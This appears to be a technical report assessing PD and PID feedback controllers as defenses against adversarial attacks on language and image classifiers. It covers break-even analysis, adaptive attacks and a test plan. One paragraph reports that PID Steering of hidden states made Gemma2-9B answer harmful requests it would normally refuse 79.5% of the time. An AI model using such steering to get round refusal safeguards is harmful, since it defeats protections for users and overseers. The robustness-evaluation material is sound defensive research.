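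On MNLI, the paper reports average improvements of nearly 10% for standard DistilBERT and 5% for adversarially trained models, while its tables give 9.0 and 4.7 points. Elsewhere, it applies the nearly 10% figure to standard models in general, which is too high. Across both datasets, the four smaller models improved by an average of 6.1 points. DistilBERT also lost more accuracy on clean MNLI inputs, 2.4 points with standard training and 3.2 to 3.4 with adversarial training.

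### How far to trust these figures

The accuracy tables give one figure per setting, with no error bars and no sign of repeated runs. If each figure comes from about 10,000 examples, the number used in the paper's timing test, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about one point either way from sampling alone. That is too small to explain improvements of 5 to 28 points, but it is about the size of most of BERT-large's improvements. Comparing both versions on the same sentences reduces this error but doesn't show how much retraining the models would change the results.

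Chen and colleagues describe the attacks as based on the characteristics of the "underlying classifier". This suggests that the attacks targeted each model without its controller, so the results apply to an attacker who doesn't know about the controller or ignores it.

The paper also tests RoBERTa-large on Adversarial NLI, a set of examples that people wrote in three rounds to fool language models. The controller raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average. The change ranged from a loss of 0.2 points on one first-round test set to a gain of 2.3 on a third-round one. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.06 to 2.10 for the average. That interval matches the spread among the six test sets, so it doesn't measure variation between runs.

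The small effect makes sense, because a difficult sentence written by a person may produce ordinary hidden states, leaving the controller little to correct.

### What the derivative term contributed

Chen and colleagues compared proportional control with PD control on SNLI, using the four smaller models, three kinds of training and all four attacks. Across these 48 combinations, proportional control alone raised accuracy by an average of 4.4 points and PD control raised it by 5.9. The proportional term therefore accounts for about three quarters of the improvement.

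| Model | Average change from adding the derivative term | Comparisons in which PD did worse than P |
|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | +3.2 points | 1 of 12 |
| RoBERTa-base | +2.7 points | 0 of 12 |
| RoBERTa-large | +0.5 points | 5 of 12 |
| BERT-large | −0.1 points | 8 of 12 |

The paper reports that PD beats P by an average of 2.35 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.68 to 3.01. The average difference across the 48 published pairs of figures is 1.6 points, which is below that interval. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

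The comparison covers only attacked text, so it doesn't show whether the derivative term lowered clean accuracy. A stronger correction can improve robustness but lower accuracy on clean inputs. In a separate test, Chen and colleagues fitted smaller surfaces, which capture 95% of the variance in clean states instead of 99%, so the controller removes more of each state. RoBERTa-large's average improvement under attack rose from 7.2 to 13.5 points, but its accuracy loss on clean inputs rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points. The derivative term may also have worked by making the correction stronger.

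### Weighing the benefit against the cost

Whether a controller raises accuracy overall depends on how many inputs attackers perturb. Let p be that share, B the number of points the controller adds on attacked inputs, and C the number it loses on clean ones. Overall accuracy then changes by

pB − (1 − p)C

The benefit and the cost are equal when

p = C / (B + C)

If the controller raises accuracy on perturbed inputs by 15 points and lowers it on clean inputs by 1 point, it breaks even when 1/16 of inputs, or 6.25%, are perturbed. If attackers perturb 100 of every 1,000 inputs, the controller corrects 15 answers and spoils 9, a net gain of 6. If they perturb only 50, it corrects 7.5 on average and spoils 9.5, a net loss of 2. If the gain on perturbed inputs is 5 points and the loss on clean inputs is still 1, the break-even share rises to 1/6, or 16.7%.

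The next table applies the formula to the models without adversarial training, using the average benefit over the four attacks.

| Model | SNLI: cost | SNLI: benefit | SNLI: break-even | MNLI: cost | MNLI: benefit | MNLI: break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 1.19 | 11.5 | 9% | 2.41 | 9.0 | 21% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.23 | 6.6 | 3% | 0.82 | 5.4 | 13% |
| BERT-large | 0.61 | 1.1 | 36% | 0.13 | 0.7 | 16% |
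| RoBERTa-large | 0.34 | 7.4 | 4% | 0.31 | 7.3 | 4% |
| OPT-1.3B | 2.55 | 19.6 | 12% | 2.62 | 18.7 | 12% |

OPT-1.3B gains by far the most under attack, but RoBERTa-large has a lower break-even share because it loses so little on clean inputs. For DistilBERT with A2T training, the break-even share on MNLI is 33%. Losses of a few tenths of a point are uncertain, and small errors in them can change the break-even share a lot.

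The break-even share also depends on the attack. For standard DistilBERT on SNLI, it is 6.5% if every attacker uses TextFooler and 19% if they all use PSO. An attack designed to defeat the controller would reduce B, and if B fell to zero, no share of attacked inputs would make up for the loss on clean inputs.

The same formula can compare two versions of a controller, using the extra gain under attack and the extra loss on clean inputs. For RoBERTa-large, switching from the 99% surfaces to the 95% ones adds 6.3 points of accuracy under attack and lowers accuracy on clean text by 5.5. The switch raises overall accuracy only if attackers perturb more than about 47% of inputs. The derivative term adds 1.6 points under attack, so if it lowered clean accuracy by just half a point, its break-even share would be about 24%.

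Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which may be wrong for a system that attackers have a reason to target. If a mistake on an attacked input does w times as much harm as one on a clean input, the break-even share becomes C / (wB + C). With w = 10 and a 1-point loss of clean accuracy (C), the share falls to 0.7% if the gain under attack (B) is 15 points and to 2% if it is 5 points.

### The cost of adversarial training

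In the 2024 experiments on text, adding the run-time controller lowered clean accuracy more than A2T adversarial training did for all four smaller models on both datasets. On SNLI, for example, DistilBERT's clean accuracy fell from 87.24% to 86.74% with A2T training, and to 86.05% when the controller was added to the standard model. In two of the eight cases, A2T training raised clean accuracy slightly. The effect of FreeLB, another form of adversarial training, ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 0.5.

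The controller's advantage was that it worked against a wider range of attacks. The figures below are for DistilBERT on SNLI, compared with the standard model.

| Change in accuracy | Clean | A2T | PSO | TextBugger | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2T training | −0.5 | +17.9 | +3.0 | +4.9 | +6.9 |
| FreeLB training | −1.6 | +3.9 | +2.7 | +2.0 | +0.8 |
| PD controller | −1.2 | +8.4 | +5.1 | +15.5 | +17.0 |

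The comparison probably favours the controller, because the attacks appear to have targeted each adversarially trained model directly, whereas the controlled model was tested against attacks designed for the classifier without its controller.

On images, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy much more. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve training methods on a small network, ResNet-18, with a perturbation bound of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy ranged from 80.35% to 83.69%, and accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.80% to 49.46%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy ranged from 51.67% to 58.78%, and accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 18.72% to 27.23%.

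Their tables don't include an undefended network. The standard CIFAR-10 classifier that Xuan and colleagues used scored 93.85% on clean images, so the drop in clean accuracy would be roughly 10 to 13 points, although the networks may differ. The drop is only about 6 points for the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's collection.

We can apply the break-even formula to these figures if we assume that an undefended classifier gets almost every attacked image wrong. The 2026 paper's new method has a clean accuracy of 82.67% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 48.08%, so its break-even share is about 19%. The share is about 7% for the most robust model in Bunzel's collection. Adversarial training loses much more clean accuracy than the text controllers do, but it also gains far more accuracy under attack, so its break-even shares are in the same range as theirs. The image results are also stronger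 evidence, because AutoAttack targets the defended model itself.

Some of the loss in clean accuracy may be avoidable. Zhao and colleagues note that the loss grows with the size of the perturbations used in training. They divided each batch of training images into 32 groups by the model's confidence in its answers. Halving the perturbation bound for only the group with the lowest confidence raised clean accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47. The model already misclassified most images in that group, and stronger perturbations seem to reinforce those mistakes.

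### Results from related PID designs

*PIDformer* builds all three PID terms into a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input. It compares two image classifiers on ImageNet, a standard transformer called DeiT and a version of DeiT with the PID terms, and reports no loss of accuracy on clean images from adding the terms.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | Added noise |
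|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 72.17% | 33.64% | 12.02% | 65.75% | 69.20% |
| DeiT with PID | 73.13% | 38.52% | 15.08% | 67.98% | 70.87% |

The SPSA attack uses only the model's scores. The PID version does better in every column, so there is no break-even point to calculate, but it still misclassifies about 85% of images under PGD.

This comparison is between two separately trained networks. The PID terms were present throughout training, so the network's weights could adapt to them, which can't happen when a controller is added to a finished classifier. The terms also act inside the network, not on its output scores. Some of the improvement may have little to do with attacks, because the PID terms are also meant to stop the descriptions of different parts of an image from becoming too similar in deep layers. The PID version also did better at labelling the regions of an image.

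The results also don't isolate PD control, because the network includes an integral term. In the paper's simplified analysis, adding a derivative term to proportional control slows down changes but leaves the final state the same. The analysis also proves that proportional control can make the effect of a perturbation as small as the designer likes by scaling down the reference. But the final state is proportional to the reference, so this shrinks the useful signal by the same factor, and the perturbation remains just as large relative to the signal.

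Nguyen and colleagues measured the side effects of PID control on language models. Their method, PID Steering, changes a model's hidden states to steer its behaviour, for example towards less toxic language. They averaged the results over ten runs and measured general ability by the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model and method | Toxic outputs | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, no steering | 4.17% | 53.1 |
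| Gemma2-2B, proportional only | 0.68% | 51.8 |
| Gemma2-2B, PID | 0.51% | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, no steering | 5.80% | 65.3 |
| Llama3-8B, proportional only | 1.21% | 64.2 |
| Llama3-8B, PID | 0.72% | 64.5 |

PID Steering removed almost 90% of toxic outputs and lowered general ability by 1.8 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.8 on Llama3-8B. As in the 2024 experiments, most of the improvement came from the proportional term, which accounted for at least 90% of the reduction in toxicity on both models. The other two terms reduced toxicity by a further 0.17 points on Gemma2-2B and 0.49 on Llama3-8B, no more than the reported variation in the PID results (0.21 and 0.49).

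In another experiment, Nguyen and colleagues used the method to make models answer harmful requests that they would normally refuse. On Gemma2-9B it succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 77.9% for a proportional method. Gemma2-9B's score on a short mathematics test fell from 83.2 to 79.2, while Gemma2-27B's score barely changed.

These experiments don't test whether a controller can correct a classifier's answers either. The models generate text, and nobody perturbs their inputs to cause a misclassification. The designer computes the error signal in advance as an average difference between two sets of example prompts, such as harmful and harmless ones. The model then uses the same steering directions for every new prompt, so the error on an individual input isn't fed back.

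## Testing against an attacker who knows about the controller

The improvements in the 2024 experiments appear to come from tests with transfer attacks. In these tests, the attacker fools the classifier without the controller, and the researchers then switch the controller on and count how many answers it corrects. A real attacker may know the controller's formula, gains and reference, and can search for a perturbation that still works after the correction.

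### Why a transfer attack says little

Suppose an attacker can change two numbers in an image of a cat, a and b, by at most 0.25 each in either direction. The classifier's margin is 1 − 5a + 2b. A proportional controller with Kp = 0.8 takes its reference from a second model, whose margin is 1 − a − 5b. The corrected margin is then

0.2 (1 − 5a + 2b) + 0.8 (1 − a − 5b) = 1 − 1.8a − 3.6b

| Perturbation | a | b | Classifier's margin | Reference's margin | Corrected margin |
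|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Best attack on the classifier alone | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 | 2 | 1.45 |
| Best attack on the whole system | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.35 |

The transfer attack leaves the controlled system with a larger margin than it had on the clean image, so the image would pass a transfer test. Reversing the sign of b produces an image that the controlled system mislabels. The classifier alone would have labelled this image correctly, so here the controller causes the mistake.

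Each system can be fooled by a perturbation within the bound, so the controller adds no robustness for this image. Accuracy under any single attack is only an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attacker. That limit can be very loose for a transfer attack, because the perturbation was optimized against a different system from the defended one.

### Following the gradient through a PD law

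To attack the whole system with PGD, the attacker needs to know how the corrected scores respond to each input number. A PD law makes this easy to calculate. If z is the present score, r the reference and e_prev the previous error, the corrected score is

z + Kp (r − z) + Kd (r − z − e_prev)

The slope of the result is 1 − Kp − Kd with respect to z, Kp + Kd with respect to r, and −Kd with respect to e_prev. With Kp = 0.5 and Kd = 0.2, these slopes are 0.3, 0.7 and −0.2. The attacker multiplies each one by the slope of z, r or e_prev with respect to the input, then adds the three products to get the slope of the result with respect to the input.

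An attack that wrongly treats the reference as fixed can give a misleading result. If Kp + Kd = 1, the slope with respect to z is zero, so the attacker gets no direction to follow and the defense looks perfect. This is gradient masking, in which the attacker's calculation fails even though perturbations that fool the system still exist. Including the reference's own gradient fixes the problem in this case.

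Repeated passes can have a similar effect. In the simplest loop, with gains of 0.5 and 0.2 and a fixed reference, the influence of the original error falls to 50% after one pass, about 8% after five and less than 1% after ten. By then the corrected score is almost equal to the reference, so the attacker can concentrate on the reference.

Some designs include a step that has no useful gradient. Suppose the controller rounds its correction to the nearest 0.1. A tiny change in the input usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the calculated gradient is zero. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues describe a standard way around this, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defense forwards, but replaces the step with a smooth one when calculating the gradient. For rounding, the attacker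 can treat the step as if it left its input unchanged. If the defense uses randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

The approximate gradient can be inaccurate as long as it points in a helpful direction often enough, because the attacker checks each perturbation on the real defense.

### The 2021 controller's reported gains

In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Close-loop Control*, Chen, Li and Zhang reported large accuracy gains from their proportional-only controller on hidden layers. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for ResNet-20, a small image classifier, with ordinary training. The controller used flat surfaces as its reference. Each cell shows accuracy without the controller, then with it.

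| Attack | Bound 2/255 | Bound 4/255 | Bound 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 21% → 56% | 11% → 40% | 8% → 20% |
| 20-step PGD | 0% → 50% | 0% → 31% | 0% → 11% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8% → 75% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 76% |

Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 88%. On CIFAR-100, the controller raised accuracy under PGD from 0% to 17% at the smallest bound, and clean accuracy fell from 69% to 60%.

The Carlini-Wagner results barely change with the bound, which suggests a problem with the test. That attack searches for a small perturbation that just fools the plain classifier. If it stops there, even a slight correction can move the image back across the decision boundary, and a larger bound makes no difference. An attacker targeting the controlled system would move the image further past the boundary.

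The controller did less for networks that had already been trained on PGD examples. On CIFAR-10, it raised such a network's accuracy under PGD from 40% to 46% at a bound of 8/255, but lowered it from 74% to 73% at 2/255. Clean accuracy fell from 83% to 80%.

Chen, Li and Zhang also tried an attack others had designed for this general type of defense. It searches within a compressed description of the data, so the perturbed image should stay on the surface of natural images, where a controller can't detect it. With perturbations bounded by 8/255, accuracy was 1% without the controller and 78% with it. They explain that the learned surfaces are imperfect and that later layers amplify the perturbation until the controller can detect it. The measured deviation was 0 at the input and 0.016, 0.044, 0.011 and 0.055 at the next four points in the network.

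This test was harder than PGD on the classifier alone, but it still didn't include the controller. The attack kept the image close to one surface at the input. An attacker who knew about the controls at the later layers could have searched for perturbations that also survived those controls.

Chen, Li and Zhang argued that a fully informed attack would take an extreme amount of computation. They reasoned that the attacker would have to make the error zero at every layer, so that the controller had nothing to correct. As an alternative to ordinary gradient attacks, which can't guarantee this, they suggested an exhaustive search backwards through the layers.

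Croce and colleagues reject this argument because a defense can make a correction and still give the wrong answer. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the proportional controller moved the state (−1, −1) to (0, −1), and the network still output "dog". The attacker needs only a wrong label, which is much easier to achieve than zero error at every layer.

### What happened under an adaptive attack

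Croce and colleagues re-tested the controller on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation bound of 2/255, where its reported results were strongest. They considered the reported 11% accuracy at 8/255 too low to compete with other defenses. No trained models were available, so they trained their own ResNet-20 and fitted flat surfaces with the published code, using 5,000 training images. Some settings were missing from both the paper and the code, so they searched for values that gave good clean accuracy and came close to the original results.

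They first repeated the transfer test, then attacked the whole system. The controller spends several rounds choosing its corrections, then adds them to the hidden states for one final pass. For the attack, they let the controller finish, held its corrections fixed and calculated the gradient of the final pass. This only approximates the true gradient because it ignores how the corrections would change with the image.

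| Test of the controlled classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.1% |
| 20-step PGD on the classifier alone | 34.5% |
| 20-step PGD with BPDA on the whole system | 9.5% |
| 100-step AutoPGD with BPDA on the whole system | 5.6% |

Without the controller, accuracy under the first PGD attack was 0%. AutoPGD is a stronger version of PGD.

The two 20-step attacks differ mainly in whether the attacker takes the controller into account, and doing so removes 25 of the 34.5 points. AutoPGD removes another 3.9. The remaining 5.6% is an upper limit, because a better approximation or more restarts might fool the controller on more images.

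If the controller lowers clean accuracy by 4 points, as in the 2021 results, a gain of 34.5 points on perturbed inputs raises overall accuracy when attackers perturb more than about 10% of inputs. With a gain of 5.6 points, that threshold rises to about 42%.

The re-test has limits too. The reproduced controller reached 34.5% under the transfer attack, while Chen, Li and Zhang reported 50%, so it may not have been as good as the original. Croce and colleagues tested only one ordinarily trained network and only the flat surfaces, and they did not test the claim that the controller improves adversarially trained networks. But the adaptive attack was simple and used few steps, and there is no obvious reason why the original settings would have blocked it.

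This result is for a proportional-only controller on the hidden layers, so it doesn't show what a derivative term would do or how well a controller on the output scores would work. The warning about transfer tests still applies, because the published PD results rely on the same kind of test and a PD law doesn't prevent an attacker from calculating gradients through it.

### What the later versions tested

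The re-test did not cover the 2022 version of the controller, for which Chen and colleagues analyse how correction changes the distance to the decision boundary. Their analysis applies to an informed attacker because it measures the shortest shift that still changes the label after the projection. The increase in distance suggests that controllers of this type could provide real protection, but it depends on an idealized network and accurate surfaces. The trained system would still need to be tested with an attack.

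In the 2024 PD paper, Chen and colleagues don't report an attack on the classifier and controller together. The fast formula should make such a test straightforward. Each correction is a fixed linear operation, so gradients pass through it without approximation. It also adds little running time, so attacking the controlled model should take little more time than attacking the original.

Text attacks may not need a new gradient calculation. A researcher could run TextFooler with the controlled model as the target. The attack would then keep replacing words after it had fooled the plain classifier, until the controller failed too.

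Chen and colleagues suggest, but do not test, a new attack based on their method. Their controller looks for corrections that minimize the running loss, so an attacker could look for perturbations that maximize it. This would probably work poorly against the controller, because a high running loss means that the hidden states are far from the clean surfaces, which is what the controller detects. A better attack would look for perturbations that cause a wrong label while keeping the running loss low.

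There appears to be no published reply to the re-test. Croce and colleagues thank the researchers whose defenses they studied for answering their questions. The 2024 paper cites the 2021 and 2022 versions and criticizes them for ignoring changes in the error and being slow, but it doesn't cite the re-test or mention the lower accuracy under adaptive attack.

### The same problem in other run-time defenses

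The 2021 controller was one of nine run-time defenses that Croce and colleagues examined. The others change the input or the network's internal values while it processes an image. The last column of the table gives the underlying classifier's accuracy under attack without the defense. The perturbation bound is 8/255 except for the closed-loop controller, where it is 2/255.

| Defense | Running time | Originally reported | Re-tested | Classifier alone |
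|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer designed to return to stable states | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| 2021 closed-loop controller | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| Lowering confidence across all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Raising confidence in the predicted class | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Making altered copies of the image agree | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| One-step repair using a discriminator | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
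| Repair guided by an attack detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Restoring structure found in natural images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Denoising with a generative model | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

Every originally reported figure was too high. Of the five defenses applied to classifiers that were already robust, none improved accuracy and four lowered it, three of them by only one or two points. Most of the comparisons used 1,000 images, which gives a sampling margin of error of about three points, although comparing both systems on the same images reduces it. The evidence that these defenses fail to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that all four lower accuracy.

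The generative model is a partial exception. It raised accuracy from 0% to 33.7% under an attack that included the whole defense, so run-time correction can make an undefended classifier harder to fool. But it took 176 times as long to run as the classifier alone and was less robust than several of the adversarially trained networks in the table.

The defense that raises confidence is the one most like an output controller with a badly chosen reference. It adjusts the image to make the classifier more confident in whichever class it already predicts. Like a controller that moves the scores towards the average for the predicted class, it almost never changes the label. It flattens the loss that attackers use, which made the defended classifier look more robust. But the result under RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, was 66.6% with and without the defense.

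The stable layer shows how a transfer test can mislead even when the attack is strong. The layer uses an idea from control theory, that small disturbances should die out as the network's state settles. The original test used images that AutoAttack had produced against another classifier, and a repeat of that test gave 60.9% accuracy. By default, AutoAttack returns the clean image when it fails to fool the classifier it is attacking. That classifier was already robust, so most of the images in the transfer test weren't perturbed. When Croce and colleagues kept the most damaging perturbation for every image, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

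An attacker may need more than the gradient of the last step to break a defense that makes many adjustments. Croce and colleagues attacked the method that makes altered copies agree by averaging the gradients from all the intermediate images, which pushed the whole sequence towards a wrong label and reduced accuracy to 3.7%. The same approach would suit an attack on a PD controller that makes repeated passes, since the attacker could target the scores from every pass.

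Running time also affects how well researchers can test a defense. An attack with 100 steps and 10 restarts runs the defense about 1,000 times per image. If each run takes 500 times as long as the classifier, the attack takes as long as 500,000 runs of the classifier alone. Researchers may therefore use fewer steps, which makes a slow defense look more robust than it is. They can also save time by attacking a shortened version of the defense. For the defense that lowers confidence across all classes, Croce and colleagues calculated perturbations with 5 adjustment steps and then tested them on the full 20-step version.

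### A test plan for a PD controller

A test of a PD controller should start with a written statement of what the attacker knows and may change. The attacker should have the classifier, both gains, the method for computing the reference and any stored scores. If the reference or controller uses random numbers, the attacker should know how it generates them but not the values it will draw. Before the final test, the designer should choose and fix the gains using separate images.

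The comparison needs several baselines:

- The classifier with no control shows whether the controller helps at all.
- A proportional controller with the same Kp shows what adding the derivative term does.
- A proportional controller with a gain of Kp + Kd shows whether the derivative term does more than strengthen the first correction.
- The reference used directly as the answer shows whether the controller improves on its own target.
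- An adversarially trained classifier with the same computing time shows whether another use of that time would work better.

Equal computing time matters most for controllers that run the classifier several times. If the controller runs it five times, the last baseline could be a larger network that takes five times as long, or the average of five predictions. The researchers should also report the time needed to produce the reference, because a second model or an image cleaner may take longer to run than the PD calculation.

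Transfer attacks are still useful as a first check. The researchers should calculate perturbations on the plain classifier, on the reference model if there is one, and on other robust classifiers. They should keep the perturbation with the highest loss for every image, including images on which the original attack failed. The controller needs further testing only if it passes this check, which is the easiest part of the evaluation.

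The adaptive attack should then include every part of the system. AutoPGD with several loss functions and random restarts is a good starting point. If the loop makes repeated passes, the researchers should try the exact gradient through all passes, the gradient of the final pass with earlier corrections held fixed, and the average over intermediate passes. They should use BPDA if the system has a detector or rounding step, and average over many draws if the reference is random. If the adaptive attack is weaker than the transfer attack, or PGD is weaker than one-step FGSM, the attack is probably faulty.

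The researchers should also test the classifier, with and without the controller, using query-only attacks, which don't depend on gradients. Two such attacks are Square, which uses the classifier's scores, and RayS, which uses only its predicted label. If the controller stores errors between queries, they should run each attack both with its memory carried over and with its memory reset before every query. A controller that looks robust only when its memory carries over may be disrupting the attacker's search without correcting labels.

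Dashtbani and colleagues' 2026 evaluation of random logit scaling is a useful model for testing the controller against an attacker who knows about it. They reported how much more often the Square attack succeeded when the attacker averaged out the defense's randomness, which gives readers a much better idea of what the defense can withstand.

An image counts as correctly classified under attack only if the system withstands every attack in the set. Suppose the adaptive attack fools the controller on 60 of 100 images, and Square fools it on 50, including 10 that the adaptive attack missed. Together they fool it on 70 images, so the robust accuracy is 30%. Reporting each attack separately would give 40% and 50%, both too high.

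For video, the attacks should also vary in length and timing. At a minimum, the test should include:

1. A perturbation of one frame, with accuracy measured on that frame and the next clean one
2. An attack that continues for many frames after a clean start
3. An attack that begins with the first frame, before the controller has a clean history
4. A perturbation that grows slowly
5. Unattacked clips in which the true class changes suddenly

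The fourth attack exploits the fact that the derivative term responds only to changes in the error. In the earlier video example, the reference was a running average, the clean margin was 2, and the proportional and derivative gains were 0.5 and 0.2. Suppose the attacker lowers the raw margin by 0.1 per frame. The reference follows it down, and the error settles at 0.5. The proportional term then adds 0.25 to the margin, and the derivative term adds almost nothing. The controller delays the first wrong label from the 21st attacked frame to the 23rd.

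A gain sweep would show whether the chosen gains perform differently from others. Five values of Kp from 0 to 1 and four values of Kd from 0 to 0.4 give 20 combinations, including the classifier with no control and several proportional-only controllers. The researchers would need to compute a new adaptive attack for each combination, because perturbations made for one setting are only transfer attacks on another. They should report clean and robust accuracy for all 20. If the best results all have Kd = 0, the derivative term isn't improving performance.

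The researchers should repeat the experiment with newly trained classifiers, refitted references and different random starts for the attacks. Running an attack ten times on one trained network measures only the variation caused by the attack's randomness. For each network, they should compare PD and proportional control on the same images and report the spread of the differences. With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, a single run can't reliably establish a gain as small as the 1.6 points that the derivative term added on average in the 2024 experiments.
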